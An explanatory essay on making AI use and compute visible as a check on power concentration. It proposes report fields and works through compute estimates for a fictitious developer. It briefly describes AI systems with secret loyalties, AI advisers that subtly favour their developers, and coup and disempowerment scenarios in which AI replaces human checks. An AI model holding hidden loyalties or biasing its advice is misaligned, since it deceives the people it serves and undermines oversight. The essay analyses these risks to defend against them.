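# Transparency about who uses which AI capabilities, and with how much compute, as a check on power concentration

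## What is the proposal, and why would visibility limit power?

Power concentration here means a small group using AI to gain large, unchecked power over everyone else. Today, rulers and company heads depend on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the state, and employees to produce goods and services. Those people can refuse, resign or tell others what they have seen. If AI systems could do most of their work, whoever controlled the systems would need far less human cooperation. One proposed safeguard is to make AI use visible, so that people outside the controlling group know who is running which systems, for what purpose, and with how much computing power, or "compute".

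### Where the idea comes from

The proposal appears in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper examines how one person or a few people could seize a state using AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development, cyber offence and political strategy. As one countermeasure, it proposes that AI projects, meaning the companies or government programmes that build the strongest systems, disclose what their models can do, who uses them, for what and with how much compute. Projects would also disclose the documents that define how a model should behave, their safeguards against coups, and their own assessment of the risk.

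Ideally, all of this would be public. Where publication would endanger national security, help people misuse the technology or reveal trade secrets, Forethought proposes sharing the information with trusted recipients instead: many of the project's employees, officials in the executive, legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as auditors and AI safety institutes. For military uses and AI research, trusted outsiders would get the information and the public would get a redacted version. Auditors would have enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and the redactions are justified.

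In December 2025 Hadshar widened the claim, suggesting that visibility into AI use and compute might help against several routes to concentrated power, whereas many other measures address only one. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded for 80,000 Hours that month, she said that nobody yet knows which route matters most, so she leans towards measures that would be useful whichever it turns out to be. She also includes mandatory transparency among the possible policies in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile she first published in April 2025 and updated that December.

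Neither the April report nor Hadshar's later suggestion specifies what a usage report would contain, how often a developer would file one, how large a use would have to be to count, or what would happen to a developer that refused to file.

### Models, compute and the work they do

Training produces or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the model to do work. Both require computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same total performance. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

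Developers use some of this capacity to serve customers and some for their own work. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases the model. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already run some models that the public cannot use. Forethought wants disclosure to cover these models in particular, because a model that helps build its successors could give them a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

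The reason for asking about models and compute together is that neither alone determines how much work a controller can get done. A rough formula for the size of an AI workforce is:

*digital workers = inference FLOP per day ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per day of human-equivalent work)*

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates how many tokens a day OpenAI could process with GPT-5 as of autumn 2025. It starts from about 480,000 H100-equivalents used for inference, which can perform around 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. That allows very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gives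 about 20 trillion, and combining the two gives a median of 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into workers is harder. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which would put the workforce at 80 million. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, a full working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which would put the workforce at between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same compute by an estimate of the human brain's processing rate gives about 100,000, which is below that interval.

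So the headcount is a very rough estimate, and it applies only to tasks the model can do. The formula still helps in deciding what to report. Doubling the number of chips doubles the workforce, and so does halving the tokens the model needs for a task. A better model may also do things that the older one could not do with any amount of compute. A register of chips would miss these differences between models, and a list of models would not show whether someone was running a hundred copies or a million. Forethought similarly argues that even if many people can use the same model, a few may still hold the inference compute needed to get the best results from it.

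It also matters what a company uses its compute for. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The projection assumes large gains in algorithmic efficiency and may well be wrong. But if something like it came true, a figure for the company's total compute would hide the most important use of its chips.

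### What reporting would leave unchanged

Reporting how AI is used doesn't require releasing the technology. A legislator could learn from a usage report that a company had put a tenth of its compute into an unreleased model for cyber operations, without receiving the model or the method for building it. Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, lets anyone with suitable hardware run it, and publishing its algorithms helps competitors build something similar.

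A reporting rule lets others see how much compute an actor has without changing that amount, whereas chip restrictions change how much the actor can obtain.

Transparency is most easily confused with sharing access, which both Forethought and 80,000 Hours list as a separate measure. Sharing access is meant to prevent exclusive access, where only one person or small group can use the strongest capabilities. Unlike telling auditors, legislators or rival firms about a model, letting them use it narrows the gap between them and its developer. But some capabilities are too dangerous to share. When a developer withholds general strategic and political capabilities from trusted outsiders, Forethought proposes monitoring as a fallback, with the outsiders seeing logs and transcripts of how the capabilities are used.

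### The routes to concentrated power

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power over a state by using AI in place of human supporters. The danger comes from AI workforces that obey a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

Economic dominance means one company, group or country becomes so rich through AI that it can steer or bypass existing institutions. In the extreme version, a developer holds a monopoly long enough to outgrow the rest of the world economy, a possibility that 80,000 Hours calls speculative.

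Gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and others have described, is the slow loss of human influence as economies, states and culture come to depend less on people. It can happen without anyone seizing power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar and Qureshi discuss how power might pass to a large number of AI systems, so that most people would lose influence without any small group of humans gaining it.

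Classifications of power concentration vary. Hadshar's December 2025 list consists of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse", the worry that governments that rely on AI revenue will lose their reason to serve citizens. Her profile for 80,000 Hours lists power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference, and places the intelligence-curse mechanism under economic forces. Her September 2025 notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, treat deliberate power-seeking and unplanned drift as two ends of a spectrum. The position on that spectrum matters for a reporting scheme because someone planning a coup has a motive to falsify the record. When people lose influence by drift, every figure may be accurate and every use lawful, so the reader has to notice a trend for which no particular actor is responsible.

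Epistemic interference is the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate in their own interests. 80,000 Hours lists several possible causes: secrecy about AI capabilities and their use, change too fast for people to follow, AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, and deliberate persuasion campaigns. Hadshar considers this the least studied part of the problem and doubts that it would lead to extreme concentration of power on its own. But it could leave people unable to resist a coup or an economic takeover.

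Qureshi objected in the interview that people have always worried about misinformation, and cited research finding that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream outlets and are fairly hard to persuade of falsehoods. Hadshar answered that people may increasingly get information through AI systems instead of directly from sources, and that a few groups, such as journalists and judges, matter more as checks on power than the average reader does. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that the erosion will happen. Reporting on AI use would address only the secrecy. It would not slow the pace of change, and officials who relied on a developer's own AI to interpret that developer's figures could still get biased advice.

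### From a record to a check on power

Hadshar's notes, which draw on Ammann's ideas, describe power concentration as the undermining of existing checks and balances. Law and elections are formal checks. Money and military force are checks as long as many actors hold some of them. Access to information is what *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* calls a soft check, and the loss of any one makes the others easier to erode. Usage reports would strengthen the soft check directly. They would affect the rest only through people who read them and then did something, so the argument for visibility depends on a sequence:

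1. Someone records the use. The developer, or the compute provider that rents it data-centre capacity, keeps track of who ran which model, for what and on how much compute.
2. The developer reports the record truthfully and includes the uses that matter.
3. A recipient understands what the record means.
4. That recipient, or someone the recipient alerts, has the power to act, for instance through a court, a legislature, a contract or a strike.
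5. There is still time for the action to make a difference.

If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier steps had succeeded, the whole sequence would succeed about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent figure is illustrative, but the calculation shows why good records alone would not be enough to limit power.

Forethought's report addresses some steps better than others. It recommends systematic logs, partly because misuse may show up only across many sessions, and it supports truthful reporting with audits and whistleblower protection. Understanding the recorded activity is harder, because preparations for a coup can resemble ordinary lobbying, and a search for software vulnerabilities looks much the same whether the goal is to fix them or exploit them. To give others the power to act, the report proposes separate measures that distribute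 authority, such as contracts that let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects. It also urges developers and governments to have safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully assist a coup.

Visibility might also deter people before anyone has acted on a report. Forethought suspects that many people who would take power are opportunists who would use a chance if they had one but would not fight through obstacles to create it. An executive who expects employees and legislators to see a large unexplained use of compute may never order it. The strength of this deterrent depends on how far the executive believes that somebody would understand the figures and be able to respond.

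If a handful of people came to make all the important decisions, ordinary voters would lose power, and so would most of those who are powerful now, including rival companies, legislators, wealthy investors and other governments. 80,000 Hours expects such people to defend their position hard, provided they can tell what is going on. Forethought adds that people all have reason to support safeguards before they know who will be in a position to seize power, and that powerful actors who rely on disclosure could resist a later attempt to remove it.

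Qureshi asked Hadshar why the majority would not win if almost nobody wants extreme concentration. Hadshar replied that the majority may not see it coming. By default, she told 80,000 Hours, it will be hard to find out who has the best models and the most compute, or to distinguish ordinary collusion among elites from a permanent loss of power. She agreed that people would fight if they could easily tell the difference and no other issue seemed more urgent. Usage reports address the lack of visibility she describes.

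They do less about the others. War, unemployment or a dispute over the rights of AI systems could distract the public. Returns to capital could also be so large that people who might have resisted accept a share of the wealth instead, knowing what they are giving up. Companies and governments already race for an advantage in AI while able to see one another doing it, although Hadshar thinks the race is in some deep sense not in their interests.

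## What would a report on AI use and compute contain, and what could be inferred from it?

The disclosures that Forethought proposes could be split between a periodic usage report and a capability report, which would cover what each model can do, whether or not it has been released. Three papers from March and April 2026 on the AI that developers run internally supply most of the fields for a usage report, although they deal mainly with misbehaving AI systems, rogue employees and the automation of research.

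### The usage report

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list questions that a developer should answer every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changes significantly. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, want head counts for each level of access. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking how a developer divides its compute among activities. A form that combined these ideas with Forethought's could look like this:

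| Field | What the developer enters | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| User | Company, team, office or customer, and the person who directs it | Several accounts may answer to one person |
| Model version | An identifier shared with the capability report; released or not | Connects the amount of use to what the model can do |
| Safeguards | On, reduced or off | A model without safeguards carries out requests that the public version refuses |
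| Access | Number of people who can run the model, retrain it or copy its weights | Some people may have access they have not yet used |
| Purpose | One of a fixed list of classes | Allows comparison with the user's normal duties |
| Compute | H100-equivalents, divided into training, experiments, internal inference and inference for customers | Gives the scale of the activity |
| Tokens | Number read and number written | Gives output without guesses about the model's size |
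| Human review | Share of the AI's work that a person checks | Indicates how many people could notice a problem |

Charnock and colleagues ask roughly how many employees can use an internal model and how senior they are. Delaney and colleagues would also distinguish people who can only run the model from those who can retrain it or access its weights. But access can differ greatly from use. A thousand employees may have access to a model while one office uses half the compute devoted to it. Forethought proposes that no team or small group of executives should have much stronger AI research capabilities than everyone else, whether through better models or more compute. Checking that rule would require figures for each team.

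The report includes a safeguards field because developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for testing, and these versions lack the usual refusals. Delaney and colleagues ask how many employees and contractors can use them. How much those people use them also matters for power concentration, so each such version needs its own line in the report.

Forethought's draft rules for legitimate use suggest four classes for the purpose field: military work, cyber operations, AI research, and general strategy and persuasion. A workable list would add safety testing, generating training data, and ordinary office and product work. Charnock and colleagues cover only models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own AI research, development or infrastructure. That definition would exclude a chief executive's use of an unreleased model to plan a lobbying campaign.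 Listing the user alongside the purpose lets a reader check whether the activity fits the user's job. For example, heavy use for cyber operations would be normal for a security team but odd for a communications office.

Compute is hard to divide into training, experiments and inference because the categories overlap. Training covers the runs that produce a model for use, and experiments are the smaller runs that test ideas. But a developer may run one model to write training data for another, which is inference that serves training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task and the developer adjusts its weights according to the results, so inference and training alternate within one job. Chan and colleagues note that developers still need to build systems for classifying compute use. Until developers agree on rules, two companies could classify the same work differently.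 Comparing one company's reports over time would be safer, as long as it kept its rules the same.

Averages can also mislead. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting how internal inference is divided, averaged over the month before publication. If an office used 5 per cent of the compute for three weeks and 85 per cent for one week, its monthly average would be 25 per cent. If the burst came in the first two months of the quarter, the report would miss it. Reporting a total for the whole quarter and each user's busiest week would reveal such bursts and take little extra work.

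Developers may well resist a form this long, and Charnock and colleagues name four items to prioritise: the worrying behaviours the developer watches for, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safeguards it has, and how much of the work on its training systems a human expert reviews. The list is a reasonable minimum for preventing accidents, but it omits who has access and how much compute they use, the two things a reader most needs to know when looking for concentrated power.

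### The capability report

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Whoever finds a dangerous capability in a model, whether the developer, a contracted tester or an independent researcher, would report it to a central office, preferably inside the US government. The office would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to agencies and companies able to prepare defences. The paper estimates that 15 staff and about $8 million a year would be enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

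Each report would identify the developer and the model, preferably by a standard identifier, and state how sensitive the information is. It would give the results of all dangerous-capability tests run during training and before release, and describe current and planned safeguards. It would also state how much compute training used and how long it took, which chips the developer used and how it networked them, where the chips were, and who provided them. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques, because a thief could use them to build a competing system.

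Two changes would make this scheme more useful against power concentration. The first is to cover more capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues start from a definition in a 2023 US executive order, which gives weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evasion of human control as examples. Many of the experts they interviewed found such definitions too vague, and the paper suggests adding persuasion, manipulation and political strategy. Forethought would also want outsiders to know about strong capabilities in AI research and military research.

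The other change is to what triggers a report. Coordinated disclosure begins when someone finds something dangerous, but usage reports need to cover every important internal model, even if the tests found nothing. Delaney and colleagues offer a suitable rule, which would include any system that is more capable than the developer's public models, has weaker safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes hidden misbehaviour harder to rule out. If such a system undermined the developer's earlier case that its internal use was safe, the developer would have 14 days to submit an update.

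Reporting could also begin before a model exists. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training where appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what they could disclose at that stage: the expected dates, compute and capability level; a description of the data; the location, owner and size of the computing cluster; the security measures; and who will test the model and for how long.

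Belfield points out that readers can check several of these items against one another. Scaling laws, the statistical relationships between a model's inputs and its performance, indicate roughly what capability to expect from a given amount of compute and data. The declared compute should also match the chips used and the dates of the training run. For example, 120,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If a developer declared only 10^26 FLOP for the run, it would have to explain what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. The chips might have broken down often, or the developer might have used them to train a second model.

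### From compute to parallel workers

Suppose a fictitious developer called Larkfield reports an average of 400,000 H100-equivalents over a quarter. It used 120,000 for training, 80,000 for experiments, 100,000 for internal inference and 100,000 for inference for customers. It left the token field blank. To estimate how much AI labour Larkfield has at its own disposal, a reader would start from the internal inference:

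*tokens per second = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation ÷ FLOP per token*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful computation. If it is 30 per cent, and each token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP, the calculation is:

*100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 ÷ (4 × 10^11) = 75 million tokens per second*

That is enough to run 750,000 copies of the model at the same time on separate tasks, each at 100 tokens a second.

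Unlike a worker, a stream runs day and night, producing about 8.6 million tokens in 24 hours. On software tasks, GPT-5 uses 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day. At that rate, Larkfield's streams could do the daily work of very roughly 0.8 to 8 million people.

Utilisation is the weakest assumption. A model generates tokens one at a time, and at each step the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often leaves the parts that do the arithmetic idle. Developers reduce this idle time by processing many requests together, but utilisation during text generation is still often well below 30 per cent. At 5 per cent, Larkfield's chips would run only 125,000 streams.

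The compute per token is also a guess, because leading developers generally don't publish the size of their models. The figure of 4 × 10^11 FLOP assumes a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token. With Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, from 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, Larkfield could run between 500,000 and 3 million streams at 30 per cent utilisation. At 600 billion FLOP per token and 5 per cent utilisation, the number falls to about 83,000, so the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 36. The assumed speed of 100 tokens a second matters less, because halving it would double the number of streams but leave the total output the same.

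Most of this uncertainty would disappear if Larkfield filled in the token field, which should be easy because developers commonly charge customers by the token. Larkfield would need to report tokens read and tokens written separately, because a model can process many tokens of a document at once and so reads faster than it writes. The token count could not replace the compute figure, because a million tokens from a large model may be worth far more than a million from a small one.

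### Measures of concentration

Larkfield's report also divides its internal inference among four users. The last column uses the central estimate of 750,000 streams.

| User | Share of internal inference | H100-equivalents | Parallel streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 40% | 40,000 | 300,000 |
| Product engineering | 30% | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Cybersecurity | 20% | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Chief executive's office | 10% | 10,000 | 75,000 |

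The simplest measure is the largest user's share, which is 40 per cent here. It would also be 40 per cent if the other users were sixty small teams with 1 per cent each, although compute would then be much more widely spread. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, takes all the users into account. It is the sum of the squares of the percentage shares:

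*HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000*

The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one user has everything. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large users that would produce the same value, which is 3.3 for Larkfield. With the sixty small teams, the index would be 1,660, equivalent to six equal users.

The index depends on whom the reader counts as one user. If the head of AI research also ran the cybersecurity team, the shares would be 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the index would rise to 4,600. If the chief executive could redirect all four teams' compute at will, it would be 10,000. The index can also differ between models. The chief executive's office has the smallest share in the table, but it might be the only user of Larkfield's newest model, in which case the index for that model would be 10,000. A low share can still represent a large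 workforce, because even a tenth of the internal compute runs 75,000 streams.

The same formula can measure concentration across the industry, with companies in place of teams. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could confidentially collect figures on how compute is distributed, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Companies may find totals easier to accept, but a reader could not calculate any company's share from them.

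Another measure is the share of compute that a developer keeps for itself. Larkfield uses half of its inference compute internally, but three-quarters of its total compute when training and experiments are included, so a reporting rule has to specify which share to report. Chan and colleagues regard a shift towards internal inference as a possible sign that AI is taking over the developer's research. They propose a related measure, compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. If that percentage rises while the number of researchers falls, fewer people are in a position to refuse an order or report a problem. But the percentage would also rise if chips became more expensive.

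Finally, a reader could measure the time between a model's first internal use and its public release, when competitors and customers don't have access to it. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced it 42 days later, but gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release. An average based only on released models would omit such a model, even though developers have exclusive access for longest when they never release a model. A report should therefore list every unreleased model and the date its internal use began.

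Nobody has yet established how high any of these figures would have to be to cause concern. Reporting on automated AI research has a similar gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how AI contributes to their development work, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has proposed a level at which it would impose limits. Without such levels, readers would have to look for sudden changes and inconsistent entries.

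### Three anomalies and their innocent explanations

Suppose that in the next quarter Larkfield's internal inference rises from 100,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents, while its inference for customers falls from 100,000 to 40,000. The internal share of inference rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the central estimate of internal streams rises from 750,000 to 1.2 million. Larkfield may be taking capacity from customers to build up its own AI workforce. Or it may have lost a large customer and used the idle chips to generate training data. In the second case, the purpose field should show data generation, and a later report should show a training run that used the data.

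Another warning sign would be a line for the chief executive's office that listed twelve people, an unreleased model with its safeguards off, 10,000 H100-equivalents, and "strategy and persuasion" as the purpose. This could be the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. The twelve people could also be testers who report directly to the chief executive and are checking whether the model can manipulate voters. Testers have good reason to use versions without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how far it could help people with virology protocols. If the twelve are testers, Larkfield's capability report should contain their results, and the heavy use should end when the tests do.

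Readers might also learn something from what is missing. Larkfield announces a training run of 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, due to finish in March, and by September has neither released a model of that size nor filed a capability report on one. The model may have turned out badly or cost too much to run, or Larkfield may be using it only to train smaller models for the public (distillation). If the usage report shows that the model still takes up 8,000 H100-equivalents of internal inference, the run is less likely to have failed. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers explain what they leave out of a risk report, since readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. The same rule would be useful for reports on AI use and compute.

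All three explanations assume that Larkfield's figures are true. Even if they are, a reader could not tell which explanation is right unless Larkfield answered further questions.

### Intent, advice and small uses

No field in either report records intent. "Strategy" covers both planning a merger and planning how to get around a court ruling, and both could use the same model, team and number of tokens. A more detailed list of purposes would help only if the people filling it in know what the work is for and are willing to disclose it.

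The reports would also leave out what an AI system advises. Delaney and colleagues want developers to describe how they use AI in major decisions, such as whether to approve a training run or how to allocate compute. A reader would then know that an AI system had advised on a decision, but not what it recommended or whether the people in charge had seriously considered the advice before agreeing. Compute figures would not reveal whether an adviser subtly favours its developer, because a biased adviser uses no more compute than an honest one.

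Some of the most important uses need very little compute. Suppose an executive has a model spend a million tokens working out how to weaken the board that supervises him. Larkfield's internal chips produce 75 million tokens a second, so this would take them about a seventy-fifth of a second. If the form listed only users with at least 1 per cent of internal inference, every user listed would be running at least 7,500 streams around the clock, and the executive would not appear. The form could instead require an entry for every use of an unreleased model or one without safeguards. But the executive might not need such a model, and if he did use one, the entry would show only that he had used it for about a million tokens.

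Changing a model can also take little compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so retraining a 200-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens needs 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which the same chips could do in less than half a second. It isn't clear that so little training could give a model a secret loyalty that would survive an audit. Forethought considers projects with large amounts of compute more likely to produce loyalties that others cannot detect, and suggests requiring more people to approve them. A usage report would be much more likely to reveal one of those large projects than to reveal a brief retraining run.

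## What is known today about who uses the strongest AI, and with how much compute?

The public has nothing as complete as Larkfield's report for any real developer. Outsiders can estimate a leading company's total compute to within a factor of about two, because data centres are large and expensive and use a lot of electricity. They know much less about how the company divides its compute. They rely almost entirely on what the companies choose to publish to learn who uses the AI and for what purposes.

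### Total compute

A few companies design nearly all AI chips, so analysts start by counting sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a count of more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026. The count relied on financial reports and analysts' estimates, since chip designers often don't publish exact sales.

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips partly from company statements. By its estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In a newsletter, Epoch AI put their share at about two-thirds. It can only label the owners of a significant minority of the chips "Other".

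Who owns AI compute is a poor guide to who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, and Anthropic's suppliers include Google, whose AI lab competes with Anthropic.

Another Epoch AI database tracks individual data centres. Epoch AI finds the sites through news reports and satellite images, and uses the images, building permits and company statements to estimate each site's power capacity, compute and cost. The images show how far construction has got and how much cooling equipment a site has, which gives some idea of the power its chips will draw. But the Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Others would therefore find that step hard to repeat.

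Satellite images also cannot identify the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had 700,000 Amazon chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, at the end of 2025. It attributes them to Anthropic because many press reports say that Amazon built the campus for Anthropic. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, is also likely linked to Anthropic, but this is less certain.

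### From gigawatts to chips

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's own disclosure that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. The number of H100-equivalents this represents depends on the age of the chips. Including its share of the equipment around it, an Nvidia H100 draws about 1,453 watts. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.53 H100s. If OpenAI had only H100s, the calculation would be:

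*1.9 × 10^9 W ÷ 1,453 W ≈ 1.3 million H100-equivalents*

If it had only GB200s, it would be:

*1.9 × 10^9 W ÷ 2,090 W × 2.53 ≈ 2.3 million H100-equivalents*

Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay for installation. It also allows a 10 per cent chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, which would mean fewer chips. It calculates the total many times, each time drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity, and the median total is 1.74 million.

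A second method, which divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the rental price of chips, gives 1.64 million for the same date. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000.

Epoch AI has similar estimates for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
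|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, at most two-fifths of the world total. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how much of their fleets goes to the AI laboratory rather than to advertising, other products or, in Google's case, cloud customers.

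Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and OpenAI has reasons to distort a rival's number. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap, and the Amazon sites make a figure above a million plausible for Anthropic. Epoch AI widens its interval to account for the uncertainty.

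Estimates of a company's compute also depend on whose chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI probably leaves these out of OpenAI's total. That choice is debatable in a study of AI revenue, but for concentration of power, who can redirect the chips matters most. OpenAI decides how to use the capacity it rents for itself, but it may be unable to move Microsoft's capacity to its own projects.

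The data in the table were already old when Epoch AI published it in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, annual growth in compute spending is about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. If compute grew as fast as spending, OpenAI's compute doubled between the data's date and publication.

H100-equivalents may also understate the growth in AI labour, because they compare only peak arithmetic speed. Running a model also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* took these into account and found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic.

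### Research, training and customers

The best-known breakdown of a developer's compute covers OpenAI in 2024 and is now out of date. Epoch AI used press reports of OpenAI's spending and estimated the cost of the final training runs for models released between spring 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, but only about $500 million of that went to the final runs. Epoch AI attributes the rest to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. OpenAI's cloud bill that year was about $6.8 billion, which leaves roughly $1.8 billion for serving users.

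The $5 billion figure is uncertain because the press had reported research compute as two items, $3 billion to train models and $1 billion in "research compute amortization", and Epoch AI found it unclear what the division meant. More importantly here, Epoch AI calculated the $4.5 billion by subtracting the cost of released models, so that figure would include the cost of any large model OpenAI had trained and kept for itself, along with the small experiments.

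By 2025, OpenAI was reportedly splitting its compute roughly evenly between research and inference. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, according to press reports that Epoch AI compiled.

Anthropic provided better evidence in autumn 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. A prospectus is more trustworthy than a leak because companies can face legal claims if they mislead investors in it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives total compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion for serving paying customers. The outlet allowed up to $640 million for free access to Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, for training, research and internal use. The same calculation for a year earlier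 gives about 52 per cent.

This is the closest public equivalent to the compute field of a usage report, but it combines the three activities that a reader would most want to separate. The total would be the same whether Anthropic spent the extra money on a bigger training run or on millions of agents working for its own staff. All of the company's work draws on one pool of chips, and the prospectus doesn't explain how managers divide it, as Tom's Hardware points out.

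Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute. Anthropic's bill rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That included $5 billion for capacity on short-term contracts, which Anthropic called significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year agreements, so its compute grew less than its spending.

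None of these figures gives the training compute of an individual closed model from 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it relied on uncertain projections of OpenAI's spending. Even a good estimate of a company's spending puts only a loose upper limit on the compute used in any one training run.

### What customers do with the models

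Anthropic and OpenAI have both published large studies of people's conversations with their chatbots. Such studies are difficult because the companies have to learn what people are doing without having staff read private messages.

Anthropic's solution is a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). A Claude model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts. The model then titles and describes each remaining group, and arranges the groups into broader categories. Analysts see these groups instead of the conversations. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reproduced the distribution of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network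 of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam, so the method can sometimes connect accounts that look separate.

The Anthropic Economic Index uses Clio to match conversations to the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks. Its first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), covered more than four million conversations, nearly half of them about software development or writing. People worked with Claude on a task, such as revising a draft, in 57 per cent of conversations and handed the task over in 43 per cent. The September 2025 edition added a million records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Those businesses handed the task over in 77 per cent of uses.

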